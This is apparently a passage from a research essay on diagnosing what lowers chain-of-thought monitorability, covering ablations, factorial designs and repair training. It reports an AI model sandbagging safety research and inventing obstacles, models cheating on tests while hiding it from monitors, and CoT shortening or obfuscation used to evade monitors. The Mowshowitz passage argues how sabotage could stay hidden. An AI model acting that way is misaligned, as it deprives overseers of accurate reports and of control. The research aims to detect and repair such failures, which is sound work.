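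An experimenter could tune both penalties until the two models write equally long CoTs on the same questions. If the model with the targeted penalty is less monitorable, then monitorability depends on what the model cuts as well as how much. A developer could then keep most of the reduction in length by exempting the kinds of remark that monitors rely on from the penalty, but only if it can do this without rewarding the model for the content of its CoT.

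## Varying pretraining, architecture and training data

A developer can remove a length penalty and retrain the model, but can't remove pretraining, the architecture or the training data. To test whether one of these lowered monitorability, the developer has to replace it with a different version and keep everything else the same. This usually takes more compute than the experiments on rewards, because the developer has to repeat all the later stages of training after any change to pretraining.

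### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data, which is text that an existing model wrote and a newer one trains on. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while RL and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability.

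This division may explain why Korbak found the two proxies for monitorability so strongly correlated, because OpenAI may have improved its pretraining and expanded its RL over the same few releases.

The proxies are convenient because they avoid many of the measurement problems described earlier. An evaluator can measure no-CoT capability just by checking answers, and can often measure controllability with a simple program that checks whether a CoT contains a forbidden word. Neither test needs a monitor, or a grader that judges why a model did something, but they also don't measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

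OpenAI nevertheless concluded from the two proxies together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their CoT. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. This finding is evidence that the trend has continued, but it can't show which of the four factors was responsible.

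### Perplexity and reasoning without a CoT

Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't trained on. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for the third model.

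A base model that gets better at predicting text plausibly also gets better at reasoning without a CoT, because pretraining rewards many small computations that the model has to do internally. For example, to predict the number that follows "17 × 24 =", the model has to do the multiplication internally because the text doesn't include the intermediate steps.

In December 2026, draganover collected evidence for this link in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post claims that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a CoT, and that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to improvements in no-CoT capability. The second claim is causal, and a correlation across models can't establish it when the models also differ in their RL and training data. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, raised the same doubt about mathematics in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity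 As Measure of Intelligence*, asking how much of the correlation between perplexity and capability exists only because everything improves over time.

A better test would compare OpenAI models with similar perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own figures show that log-perplexity changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. Log-perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If perplexity is the main influence on no-CoT capability, models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 should perform similarly without a CoT. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 would make an especially good pair, because their perplexities are similar but their post-training was very different. If GPT-5.5 does much better than GPT-4.5 without a CoT, something other than perplexity must matter.

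This test requires comparable perplexity figures. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured them on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 0.80 and 1.00. Reporting the loss per byte of text would remove this difference.

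Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities can be compared directly. Microsoft reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Comparing the no-CoT capability of the finished models would show how well perplexity predicts it when two companies did nearly everything else differently. However, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A base model that had seen more code in that style might have a lower perplexity but be no better at mathematics without CoT.

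To test the causal claim, a developer would have to vary pretraining within one recipe:

1. Train several base models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mix of data, but with different amounts of compute, so that they end at log-perplexities of, say, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.
2. Give each of them the same RL and other post-training.
3. Measure no-CoT capability and g-mean² for each finished model.

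If both measures change steadily across the three models, more pretraining lowers monitorability under this recipe. But the developer set the compute, and lower perplexity is only one of its effects. To test whether perplexity itself is a good guide, the developer could reach 0.85 in several ways, such as training a large model briefly, training a small one for longer or using cleaner data. If the resulting models are equally capable without a CoT, it doesn't matter much how a developer lowers perplexity. If the model with the most layers does best, depth has an effect beyond lowering perplexity. The LessWrong post similarly argues that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect of perplexity.

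### Two opposite results about RL

OpenAI's finding that RL can raise controllability seems to contradict its March 2026 announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The announcement introduced CoT-Control, the set of tasks that OpenAI later used on Astra. A model's score is the share of its CoTs that follow the instruction it was given.

Of the 13 reasoning models tested, no current frontier model scored above 15.4 percent. The models generally understood the instructions. The Decoder reported that they complied in 37.8 to 69.3 percent of cases when similar instructions applied to the final output. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its CoT, noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

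To study RL, the researchers followed OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, as it trained on mathematics. Its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. The November study covered OpenAI's much larger models, whose RL includes many other kinds of task. But the differences between OLMo and OpenAI's models can't fully explain why the effect of RL varies, because it also varied between Astra and OpenAI's earlier models.

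CoT length may explain part of the fall in OLMo's controllability. RL on mathematics often makes CoTs longer, and longer CoTs are harder to control. With the exponent of −0.368 from the previous section, a tenfold increase in length would reduce compliance to 10^−0.368, or about 43 percent, of its earlier level. CoTs would have to become about 500 times longer for length alone to reduce compliance by a factor of ten. Unless length matters much more for OLMo than for the models used to estimate that exponent, RL must also have reduced controllability in some other way.

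The training tasks are a more promising explanation. Maths problems with automatic answer checks don't reward a model for following style instructions, so training on them may make the model less likely to follow such instructions. Other RL tasks do reward following detailed instructions in the output. Because the same parameters produce the CoT, training on these tasks could also make the model more likely to follow instructions there. This effect would be stronger if reasoning increasingly blends with supervised messages, as Pachocki says in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

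The starting model could also matter. "Zero" in the OLMo model's name usually means that RL began directly from the base model, without supervised training on reasoning first. A base model's reasoning is still ordinary text that continues a prompt, so it may take on whatever style the prompt specifies. RL could then replace this flexibility with a fixed style, whereas a model whose style is already fixed when RL begins has less flexibility to lose. The March work also found that larger open-weight models were somewhat more controllable, although the gains shrank as size increased.

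Model-generated data could raise controllability in another way. When a developer generates training text, it may instruct the older model on how to format or phrase its reasoning. If the developer keeps those instructions in the training data, the new model would train on many examples of reasoning that follows them. If the developer removes them, the new model would learn the style but perhaps not how to change it on request. Training two copies of one model on the same transcripts, with and without the instructions, would test this.

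Higher scores might also reflect familiarity with the test. CoT-Control has been public since March, and training on similar instructions could raise a model's score without giving it general control over its CoT. In the March work, the researchers used an automated search to find prompts that raised compliance, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of instruction, which is some evidence that control can be narrow. Evaluators should therefore include instructions written after the new model's training ended.

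To test the effect of the tasks directly, an experimenter could train one copy of an open-weight model on mathematics and another on a mix of mathematics and instruction following, then compare their controllability at the same CoT length throughout training. The experiment should also measure monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, RL on instruction-following tasks raised g-mean², a measure of monitorability. If the same training also raises controllability, then a rise in controllability doesn't always mean that monitorability has fallen.

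### Architecture and the September account of Astra

OpenAI said in September that architecture didn't explain the rise in Astra's controllability. The November finding on architecture is compatible with that, because the finding concerns the other proxy, no-CoT capability.

It fits less easily with Korbak's broader claim that the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture. A model that can solve more problems silently might write shorter CoTs, and shorter CoTs account for most of Astra's drop. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra is hard to monitor* that OpenAI accepted that recurrent depth had some effect on Astra's monitorability, but not a major one. The two accounts are consistent if the architectural effect was small.

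A new architecture could account for a large or small share of a gain in reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). Suppose the length of task that a model can do without a CoT grew eightfold between two releases, which is three doublings. If the new architecture alone would have doubled the length, it accounts for one of the three doublings. If it would have increased the length by only 10 percent, it accounts for about a twentieth of the gain, measured in doublings. An investigator can't determine which case applies to Astra just from knowing that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT.

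An architectural change may also lower perplexity, and an analysis could then wrongly attribute its effect to pretraining. Suppose looping reduces a model's log-perplexity from 0.82 to 0.79, and this improves its reasoning without a CoT. An analyst who compares looped and ordinary models only at equal perplexity would miss that part of the effect, because perplexity is a mediator, as CoT length was for the length penalty. The developer can measure the total effect by training both architectures on the same data with the same compute and letting the perplexities differ.

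If a trained looped model can run with fewer loops, the evaluator can reduce its depth without spending compute on retraining, and measure whether its CoT gets longer and more informative. This keeps the weights and training history the same. But a model may perform badly with a number of loops that it rarely used in training, and its CoT would then be weak evidence of what an ordinary model of that depth would have written.

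According to Инк, the November study linked the loss of transparency to architectural choices, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to rising capability. This is more useful than blaming "intelligence" because a developer can change the first three. Korbak co-wrote the study, which adds detail to his earlier explanation.

### From the proxies to monitorability

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write out its reasoning. How much a rise in no-CoT capability lowers monitorability therefore depends on the model's habits. A simple formula for the monitor's true positive rate makes this clear:

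TPR = d × (1 − s + s × w).

Here s is the share of misbehaviour that the model could carry out without a CoT, and w is how often it writes down the incriminating reasoning in those cases. When the reasoning is written down, the monitor catches the misbehaviour at rate d. The formula assumes that the model always writes the reasoning when it needs a CoT to misbehave, and that the monitor catches nothing when the reasoning is missing.

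Say d is 0.9 and s rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between two models:

| How often the model writes reasoning it doesn't need (w) | Old model, TPR | New model, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% of the time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Half the time | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The same gain in no-CoT capability leaves monitorability unchanged in the first row and lowers it by 0.18 in the last. An investigator who measures only s can't tell which row applies. The investigator could estimate w by taking problems that the model solves without a CoT, letting it write one, and counting how often the important steps appear.

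This habit can change with the situation. Korbak reported that when Astra knows it is being monitored, it can disproportionately shorten its CoT and so evade a monitor that reads only the CoT. The evaluator should therefore measure w both with and without mentioning the monitor to the model. A high w in ordinary use may not hold when the model has been told to evade detection.

Controllability has a similar weakness as a proxy. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their CoT were no better at evading monitors, so a rise in controllability can be a false alarm. The March announcement pointed out that other causes, such as direct pressure on the CoT, could lower monitorability even when controllability is low, so the proxy can also miss a real decline.

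One of Astra's results suggests that control over form doesn't extend to everything in the CoT. OpenAI told Astra to make its reasoning either more or less monitorable, then had a CoT monitor look for cheating. The monitor caught less cheating when Astra was trying to be less monitorable, but Astra seemed unable to become more monitorable on request. Mowshowitz found the failure very strange, because showing one's work should be easy for a model that can follow more arbitrary instructions. A developer probably shouldn't count on recovering lost monitorability just by asking for it.

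A second experiment tested evasion more directly. Astra had to solve a mathematical side task during other work without the monitor noticing. It could solve the side tasks, but a monitor with access to the CoT and the actions detected every one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* tentatively concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Mowshowitz objected that a misbehaving model can use its CoT without writing anything incriminating there. He compared it to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train schedules and the price of eggs. A long act of sabotage might similarly need an hour of ordinary technical reasoning and only a brief silent decision about what to break. The mathematical test was easier for the monitor, because any line of irrelevant maths exposed the model. The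 longest task that a model can do without a CoT is therefore not a safe upper limit on what it could hide.

OpenAI also found cause for concern in Astra's ordinary behaviour, rather than in a proxy. Its researchers noticed that Astra, when doing safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist (*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, as quoted by thezvi). In most of these sessions, the CoT contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a follow-up test with otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this behaviour.

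This is more relevant than a score for following instructions, because nobody told Astra to hide anything. Still, it isn't clear that the CoT left out a decision, because Astra may never have decided to do badly. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that Astra found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Its CoTs often included brief ethical doubts, so a monitor trained to look for such doubts might predict the poor work even without an admission.

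### Capability is not a switch

A control run of Astra "without its extra intelligence" is harder to define than one without CoT pressure, because capability results from the data, the compute, the architecture and the RL. The developer could make Astra less capable by using a smaller base model, stopping pretraining early or doing less RL. Each change would remove a different set of possible causes of the drop, and the resulting models could differ in monitorability even if they had the same benchmark scores.

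Capability is hard to treat as a confounder because it may also mediate the effect of the training data. A developer might add model-generated data and find that monitorability falls while capability rises. The new data may have taught the model to write guarded CoTs. It may also have made the model better at solving problems without writing out the steps, so its CoTs are shorter. In the second case, the data lowered monitorability by raising capability, so it would be wrong to attribute the drop to capability instead of the data.

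Comparing checkpoints of equal capability can separate these explanations. The developer takes the finished model from the old recipe and finds a checkpoint in the new recipe that can do equally long tasks without a CoT. The results might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Longest task without a CoT | g-mean², case A | g-mean², case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, finished | 3 minutes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
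| New recipe, early | 3 minutes | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| New recipe, finished | 30 minutes | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In case B, 0.14 of the 0.18 drop is already present when the two recipes are equally capable. Greater no-CoT capability can't explain that part, so the developer should look for another cause in the new recipe. In case A, almost all of the drop appears while the new model becomes more capable. This is consistent with greater capability causing the drop but doesn't prove it, because a length penalty or a harmful reward could have lowered monitorability over the same period.

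If better pretraining produced the gain in silent reasoning, a checkpoint from the start of RL will already have most of that gain. The developer would then have to take a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining and give it its own round of RL. The resulting model may be unusual in other ways, because it never finished pretraining.

The choice of capability measure also affects the answer. When OpenAI matched a small model at high effort with a larger one at low effort, the two were equally capable *with* a CoT, but the smaller model probably depended on it more. Models matched on ordinary benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in no-CoT capability.

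Training after pretraining can change monitorability even when the base model stays the same. Anwar and colleagues began with three models whose CoTs had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They then trained each model further, rewarding informative CoTs without using a monitor or labels, and monitorability improved in all three. This is good evidence that a base model's capability doesn't fully determine how monitorable it will be, although it doesn't show that the same method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

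Mowshowitz estimated that a model with Astra's general capabilities should be able to do maths problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without a CoT, but UK AISI measured roughly 30 minutes. OpenAI could match Astra checkpoints to Sol in two ways. A checkpoint that equals Sol on ordinary benchmarks would show whether Astra's recipe makes it more capable without a CoT at the same general level. A checkpoint that equals Sol without a CoT would show whether Astra's reasoning is less monitorable even when it has to write down as much of it as Sol does. If Astra is more capable without a CoT in the first comparison but no less monitorable in the second, OpenAI should look for the cause in pretraining or architecture before changing its RL.

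## Separating several causes that act together

A frontier training run usually contains several suspected causes of a drop in monitorability. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of the CoT, it thought it very plausible that training on older models' outputs and spillover from rewards on the new model's own outputs mattered more than the grading. A developer could test each cause with its own control run, but the measured effects may not add up to the observed drop, because the effect of one cause can depend on whether another is present.

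### A two-by-two experiment

A factorial experiment trains a version of the model for every combination of the suspected causes. Suppose a developer used both a length penalty and indirect CoT pressure, in the form of penalties on bad-looking outputs. It trains four versions from the same checkpoint on the same tasks and gets these values of g-mean²:

| | No indirect pressure | Indirect pressure |
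|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Length penalty | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With both causes present, the score is 0.30 lower than with neither. Adding only the length penalty lowers it by 0.10, and adding only the indirect pressure lowers it by 0.08. These separate effects add up to 0.18, which leaves 0.12 of the drop unexplained.

The developer could also start from the full recipe and remove one cause at a time. Removing the penalty raises the score by 0.22, from 0.50 to 0.72, and removing the pressure instead raises it by 0.20, to 0.70. Together these gains appear to explain 0.42, more than the whole fall.

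The two calculations disagree because the causes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = 0.30 − (0.10 + 0.08) = 0.12.

Adding one cause at a time misses the interaction, because no version contains both causes. Removing one cause at a time counts the interaction twice, because removing either cause also removes the interaction. If the separate effects sum to 0.18 and the interaction adds 0.12, the effects measured by removal sum to 0.18 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.42.

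An interaction like this is plausible. A length penalty forces the model to leave something out, and without other pressure it may mostly drop repetition. If penalties on outputs have also caused candid remarks to lower the reward, the model may drop those remarks first.

The interaction also appears if we measure the effects as ratios instead of differences. The penalty alone leaves 87.5 percent of the original score, and the pressure alone leaves 90 percent. If these effects multiplied, the version with both would score 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.63, well above its actual score of 0.50.

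Causes can overlap as well as reinforce each other. Suppose either the penalty or the pressure is enough to remove the incriminating remarks, so that the score is 0.50 with either one or with both. Removing just one then leaves the score unchanged, and a developer who ran only removal experiments would conclude that both were harmless. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes the same failure in finance, where removing one factor at a time can assign no performance to either of two factors that both contributed. It also happened in *ModelLens* (2026), a machine learning system that uses models' names and descriptions to choose one for a task. Names and descriptions each helped a lot alone but added little once the other was included, and removing one at a time obscured this.

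In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested changes to RL training both by adding them to a basic recipe and by removing them from the finished one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and estimated the pass rate that each recipe would approach as compute increased. Adding more precise arithmetic in the final layer to the basic recipe raised this ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference. Something else in the finished recipe, perhaps its newer loss function, probably prevented the same numerical problems.

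The comparison is imperfect because the runs with the basic recipe were initially much shorter, and the study measured pass rates, not monitorability. But it is a good reason to ask which kind of ablation a developer ran before accepting that part of its training had no effect.

### Dividing up the interaction

A developer may still want a single number for each cause. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. The penalty costs 0.10 if it comes first and 0.22 if it comes second, and the pressure costs 0.08 or 0.20:

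penalty: (0.10 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.16

pressure: (0.08 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.14.

These add up to 0.30 because each cause gets half of the interaction. The equal split is a convention. The four scores show that combining the causes lowered monitorability by an extra 0.12, but they don't determine how to divide that amount, since both causes were needed to produce it. If the developer had penalised outputs for years and added the length penalty only for the new model, it could just as reasonably assign the whole interaction to the length penalty, and so attribute 0.22 of the drop to it.

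The Shapley value also doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. Removing the penalty from the full recipe recovers 0.22, although the penalty's Shapley value is 0.16. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input averages 0 and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of changing X₁. A developer deciding what to change should therefore look at the scores of the versions it could switch to.

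With two causes, the ranking doesn't depend on the method. The penalty comes out 0.02 worse than the pressure whether the developer adds causes, removes them or averages, because the gap always equals the difference between the two single-cause versions' scores (0.72 − 0.70). With three or more causes, the ranking can also depend on the method. Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of causes. *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses this approach to attribute a model's performance to its training settings. Earlier work changed the settings one after another, which can't capture all the interactions.

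### Variation between seeds

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines four noisy scores. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the developer trains each version n times, then

standard error of the interaction = 2σ / √n.

With σ = 0.05 and three runs of each version, the interaction's standard error is about 0.06, so an interaction of 0.12 is only two standard errors from zero. The Shapley values are more precise, with a standard error of about 0.03. But they differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.04, so the developer couldn't tell which cause lowered monitorability more.

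Monitorability can vary much more than that between runs. Anwar and colleagues retrained a damaged 7-billion-parameter model with five seeds to make it more monitorable. The monitor's true positive rate averaged 0.37 with a standard error of 0.07, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that much variation, reducing the standard error of an interaction to 0.04 would take 64 runs of each version, or 256 in total. With a standard deviation of 0.05, six or seven runs of each version would be enough.

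Results can vary across training seeds while other measures stay stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The seed affected the results more than any tested change to the data or recipe. Yet average CoT length stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the model always reasoned in Greek. Steady CoT length therefore doesn't show that monitorability is steady too.

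In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, the pass rates of models trained with RL on code varied little across three seeds. The standard deviation was at most about half a percentage point for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one. Developers therefore need to estimate the variation in the measure they care about directly, rather than infer it from the variation in accuracy.

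Three runs are often too few to estimate how much results vary between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL outside language models, found that the uncertainty in its results shrank from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, and the interval was wider after 20 runs than after three. A factorial experiment helps because the developer can pool the variation between runs of the same version across all four versions, if it is about the same in each.

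Some of the variation comes from testing rather than training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each on maths tests. Changing only the random seed of the evaluation gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on tests of 30 or 40 questions. The developer can reduce this variation with little compute by collecting more transcripts from each trained model, but that won't reduce the differences between training runs.

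### The cost of a full design

Each of the longer ablations by Khatri and colleagues took 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). A two-by-two experiment with three seeds per condition needs 12 runs. At that length, the runs would take 192,000 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, almost half of what their entire study used.

Doing this with a released model would take more compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Twelve such runs would take 45 percent as much compute as pretraining. Developers have since increased RL's share of compute. If one suspected cause is the architecture, the developer also has to repeat pretraining. It isn't surprising that OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant after its grading accident but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

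The number of versions doubles with each additional cause. Of the nine candidate causes, five are training choices that a developer can vary: direct CoT pressure, indirect CoT pressure, the length penalty, the architecture and the training data. Testing every combination of these five would require 2⁵ = 32 versions. With a well-chosen half of them, a developer can estimate the effect of each cause and the interaction of each pair, provided that interactions among three or more causes are negligible. Changing the monitor or grader requires no additional training runs.

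### Branching from a late checkpoint

A substitute that takes less compute is to save a checkpoint late in training and run only the remainder in several versions. If the remainder is the last tenth of RL, 12 branches take as much compute as 1.2 full RL runs. All the branches share the same earlier training, so it can't explain differences between them.

The suspected causes have already been acting for most of the run, so removing the length penalty for the last tenth tests whether the damage reverses, not whether the penalty caused it. A model that has learned to leave out certain remarks may keep doing so, because nothing in the reward encourages it to bring them back. If monitorability recovers in the branch without the penalty and not in the others, the penalty was probably involved. If it doesn't recover, the penalty may still have caused the whole drop.

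Branching from a checkpoint that predates both causes avoids this problem, but a short run may then miss damage that develops slowly. Khatri and colleagues could accurately predict the pass rate in the second half of a 16,000 GPU-hour run from the first half, because it followed a smooth curve. The harm in Baker and colleagues' experiment appeared late, so a curve fitted to its early steps would have given the wrong prediction.

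Saved checkpoints are most useful when a developer wants to test many follow-up treatments. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to produce shorter CoTs, saved the model after 100 and 200 steps, and started further training from both checkpoints and from the original model. This let them test the follow-up training at three amounts of compression while running the compression only once. A frontier developer could likewise train one or two combinations in full and branch from saved checkpoints for the rest, then check whether the two methods agree on any combination it has run both ways.

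### From small models to large ones

Most published ablations use small open-weight models, and their results may not carry over to a frontier model, partly because the effect of a cause can depend on no-CoT capability. In the previous section's formula, TPR = d × (1 − s + s × w), suppose d is 0.9 and a length penalty lowers w, the rate at which the model writes down reasoning it doesn't need to write, from 0.9 to 0.5. In a small model that needs no CoT for a fifth of its misbehaviour (s = 0.2), the TPR falls by 0.07. In a large model with s = 0.6, the same drop in w lowers the TPR by 0.22. An experiment on the small model would therefore identify a real cause but underestimate its effect on the large model by a factor of three.

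The same change can also raise monitorability in one study and lower it in another. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, small models became more open about hints under a length penalty, contrary to earlier work. The gains in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* depended strongly on the training data, even within one model family.

Some causes have no effect in certain models. *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads To CoT Obfuscation* (Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, March 2026) reported preliminary results on models trained on documents that describe the monitoring of their CoT. Anwar and colleagues reproduced the obfuscation in GPT-OSS-120B but not in two other open-weight models. Qwen3-32B learned to deceive customers but not to hide the deception in its CoT, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't learn to deceive customers. A researcher who had tested only those two models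 might have dismissed the cause.

Interactions can also change with the model. Khatri and colleagues found that the arithmetic fix made little difference to their finished recipe in the 8-billion-parameter model but improved training in the much larger Llama-4 Scout. They also found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. For example, training with small batches improved the pass rate faster at first but levelled off at a lower one.

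Developers already have a way to deal with causes that act together in pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing every change to the pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, the developer compared the compute that the changed recipe used with the compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. This exposed interactions between the data, the recipe and the implementation early. The developer also limited the smaller models' data so that it would be as scarce for them as for the final model.

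A monitorability ladder could work the same way. Suppose a length penalty lowers monitorability by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 in three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The trend predicts a drop of 0.12 in the next. The developer could then test the prediction by training only two versions at that size, one with the penalty and one without. If the effect varies erratically or changes sign between sizes, results from small models aren't a reliable basis for predicting the effect in the large one.

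Researchers also have to scale the strength of the pressure. An experiment on a small model usually applies strong pressure to a few thousand attempts, while an accident at a frontier developer may apply weak pressure to many more. Redwood Research assumed that the two trade off in proportion. If the CoT's influence on the reward is a ten-thousandth as large as the overall spread of rewards, 100 million attempts would change the CoT about as much as 10,000 attempts in which the CoT determined the whole reward. That change could be substantial, since Anwar and colleagues compressed GPT-OSS-120B's CoT with about 3,200 attempts. The assumption is uncertain, though Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it, and it covers only a single cause acting alone.

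### Three models with known damage

Investigators who can't afford to rerun a frontier model's training can still practise on models whose damage they understand. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues built three such models and tried to repair them all with the same objective.

The objective is the reward from their earlier paper, which measures how much each CoT reveals about the output that follows it, divided by the output's length. The first of two additions caps the reward within each group of attempts, so that the model gains most by improving its least informative CoTs. The second penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. Without this penalty, the model could earn reward with a private code, such as starting the CoT with "First" before an honest solution and "Now" before a cheat. The CoT would predict the output perfectly, but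 a monitor wouldn't know what to look for.

Without a monitor or labels, the training can't target the property that a particular monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues split the information in the CoT into two parts in their earlier paper:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The left side is everything the CoT reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X reveals. The first term on the right is what the CoT reveals about the property Y, such as cheating, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. Training could raise the total from 0.5 to 0.8 by raising only the second term, and the monitor would be no better at detecting Y. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method helps.

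The first damaged model was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps with a length penalty. Further training recovered 56.3 percent of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions, 42.4 percent on general knowledge and 23.6 percent on competition maths. These recoveries are smaller than the "most or all" claimed in the paper's abstract across the three models. The model kept between 72 and 82 percent of the reduction in length.

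These shares are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. A recovery of 56.3 percent implies a score of about 3.66 on the science questions, but a separate comparison lists 3.465 for what appears to be the same model, slightly below its score of 3.480 before the repair. A different round of judging might explain the gap, but until the researchers confirm the reason, the compression result is weaker evidence than the other two.

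The second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to pass the visible tests of programming problems without triggering a CoT monitor. It cheated in 86.3 percent of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the repair, it cheated in 26.6 percent of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9 percent of the other attempts. The g-mean² rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5 percent) but raised false alarms on 20.1 percent of the other attempts.

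The third model used the documents from Haskins and colleagues. These documents first taught GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent, to conceal product defects, and then described a CoT monitor and the threat of shutdown if it found signs of concealment. The model denied known defects in 55.6 percent of cases, and the monitor caught 39.5 percent of the denials. After the repair, the model denied them in 24.5 percent of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the denials. The remaining denials might have been easier to catch, so the researchers also looked only at scenarios that produced denials both before and after the repair. In those scenarios, the detection rate still rose from 38.6 to 92.6 percent.

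Part of the improvement came from better behaviour. To find out how the programming model had changed, Anwar and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment that needed no additional training. They let the damaged and the repaired model each write CoTs, then had both models write code from each CoT. The figures are the shares of programs that passed every test:

| | Damaged model writes the code | Repaired model writes the code |
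|---|---|---|
| Damaged model's CoT | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Repaired model's CoT | 47.6% | 48.2% |

Nearly all of the 36.2-point gain comes from the new CoTs. The interaction is only 1.8 points, so adding, removing and averaging give answers within about two points of each other. The repaired model mostly wrote reasoning that led to honest code, rather than continuing to cheat and admitting it.

### Why recovery doesn't identify the cause

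Suppose a developer applies this training to a model whose monitorability has dropped for unknown reasons, and the score recovers. The same remedy worked after compression, after training against a monitor, and after training on synthetic documents. If recovery is about equally likely after all three, it doesn't change how probable each cause is relative to the others.

Recovery doesn't even establish that training had damaged the model, because the same objective also helped undamaged models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, it raised one monitor's balanced accuracy from 60.5 to 70.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The remedy could likewise make a frontier model more monitorable than before without reversing the greater no-CoT capability that caused the original drop.

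The three models recovered to different degrees, but this doesn't show that one cause is easier to reverse than another. The models also differed in size, task and severity of damage, and the researchers scored the compressed model by a different measure.

Remedies that should work for only one cause would be more useful for telling causes apart. A larger token budget should help a model with a compressed CoT more than one that learned to evade a monitor. Telling the model that nobody will read its CoT might help a model trained on documents about monitoring, but should do little for one with a compressed CoT. An investigator could record how models with known causes respond to several such treatments, then look for the closest match to the unexplained model. The responses might overlap too much for this to work, especially when two causes act together, so the method needs testing on models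 whose causes are known.

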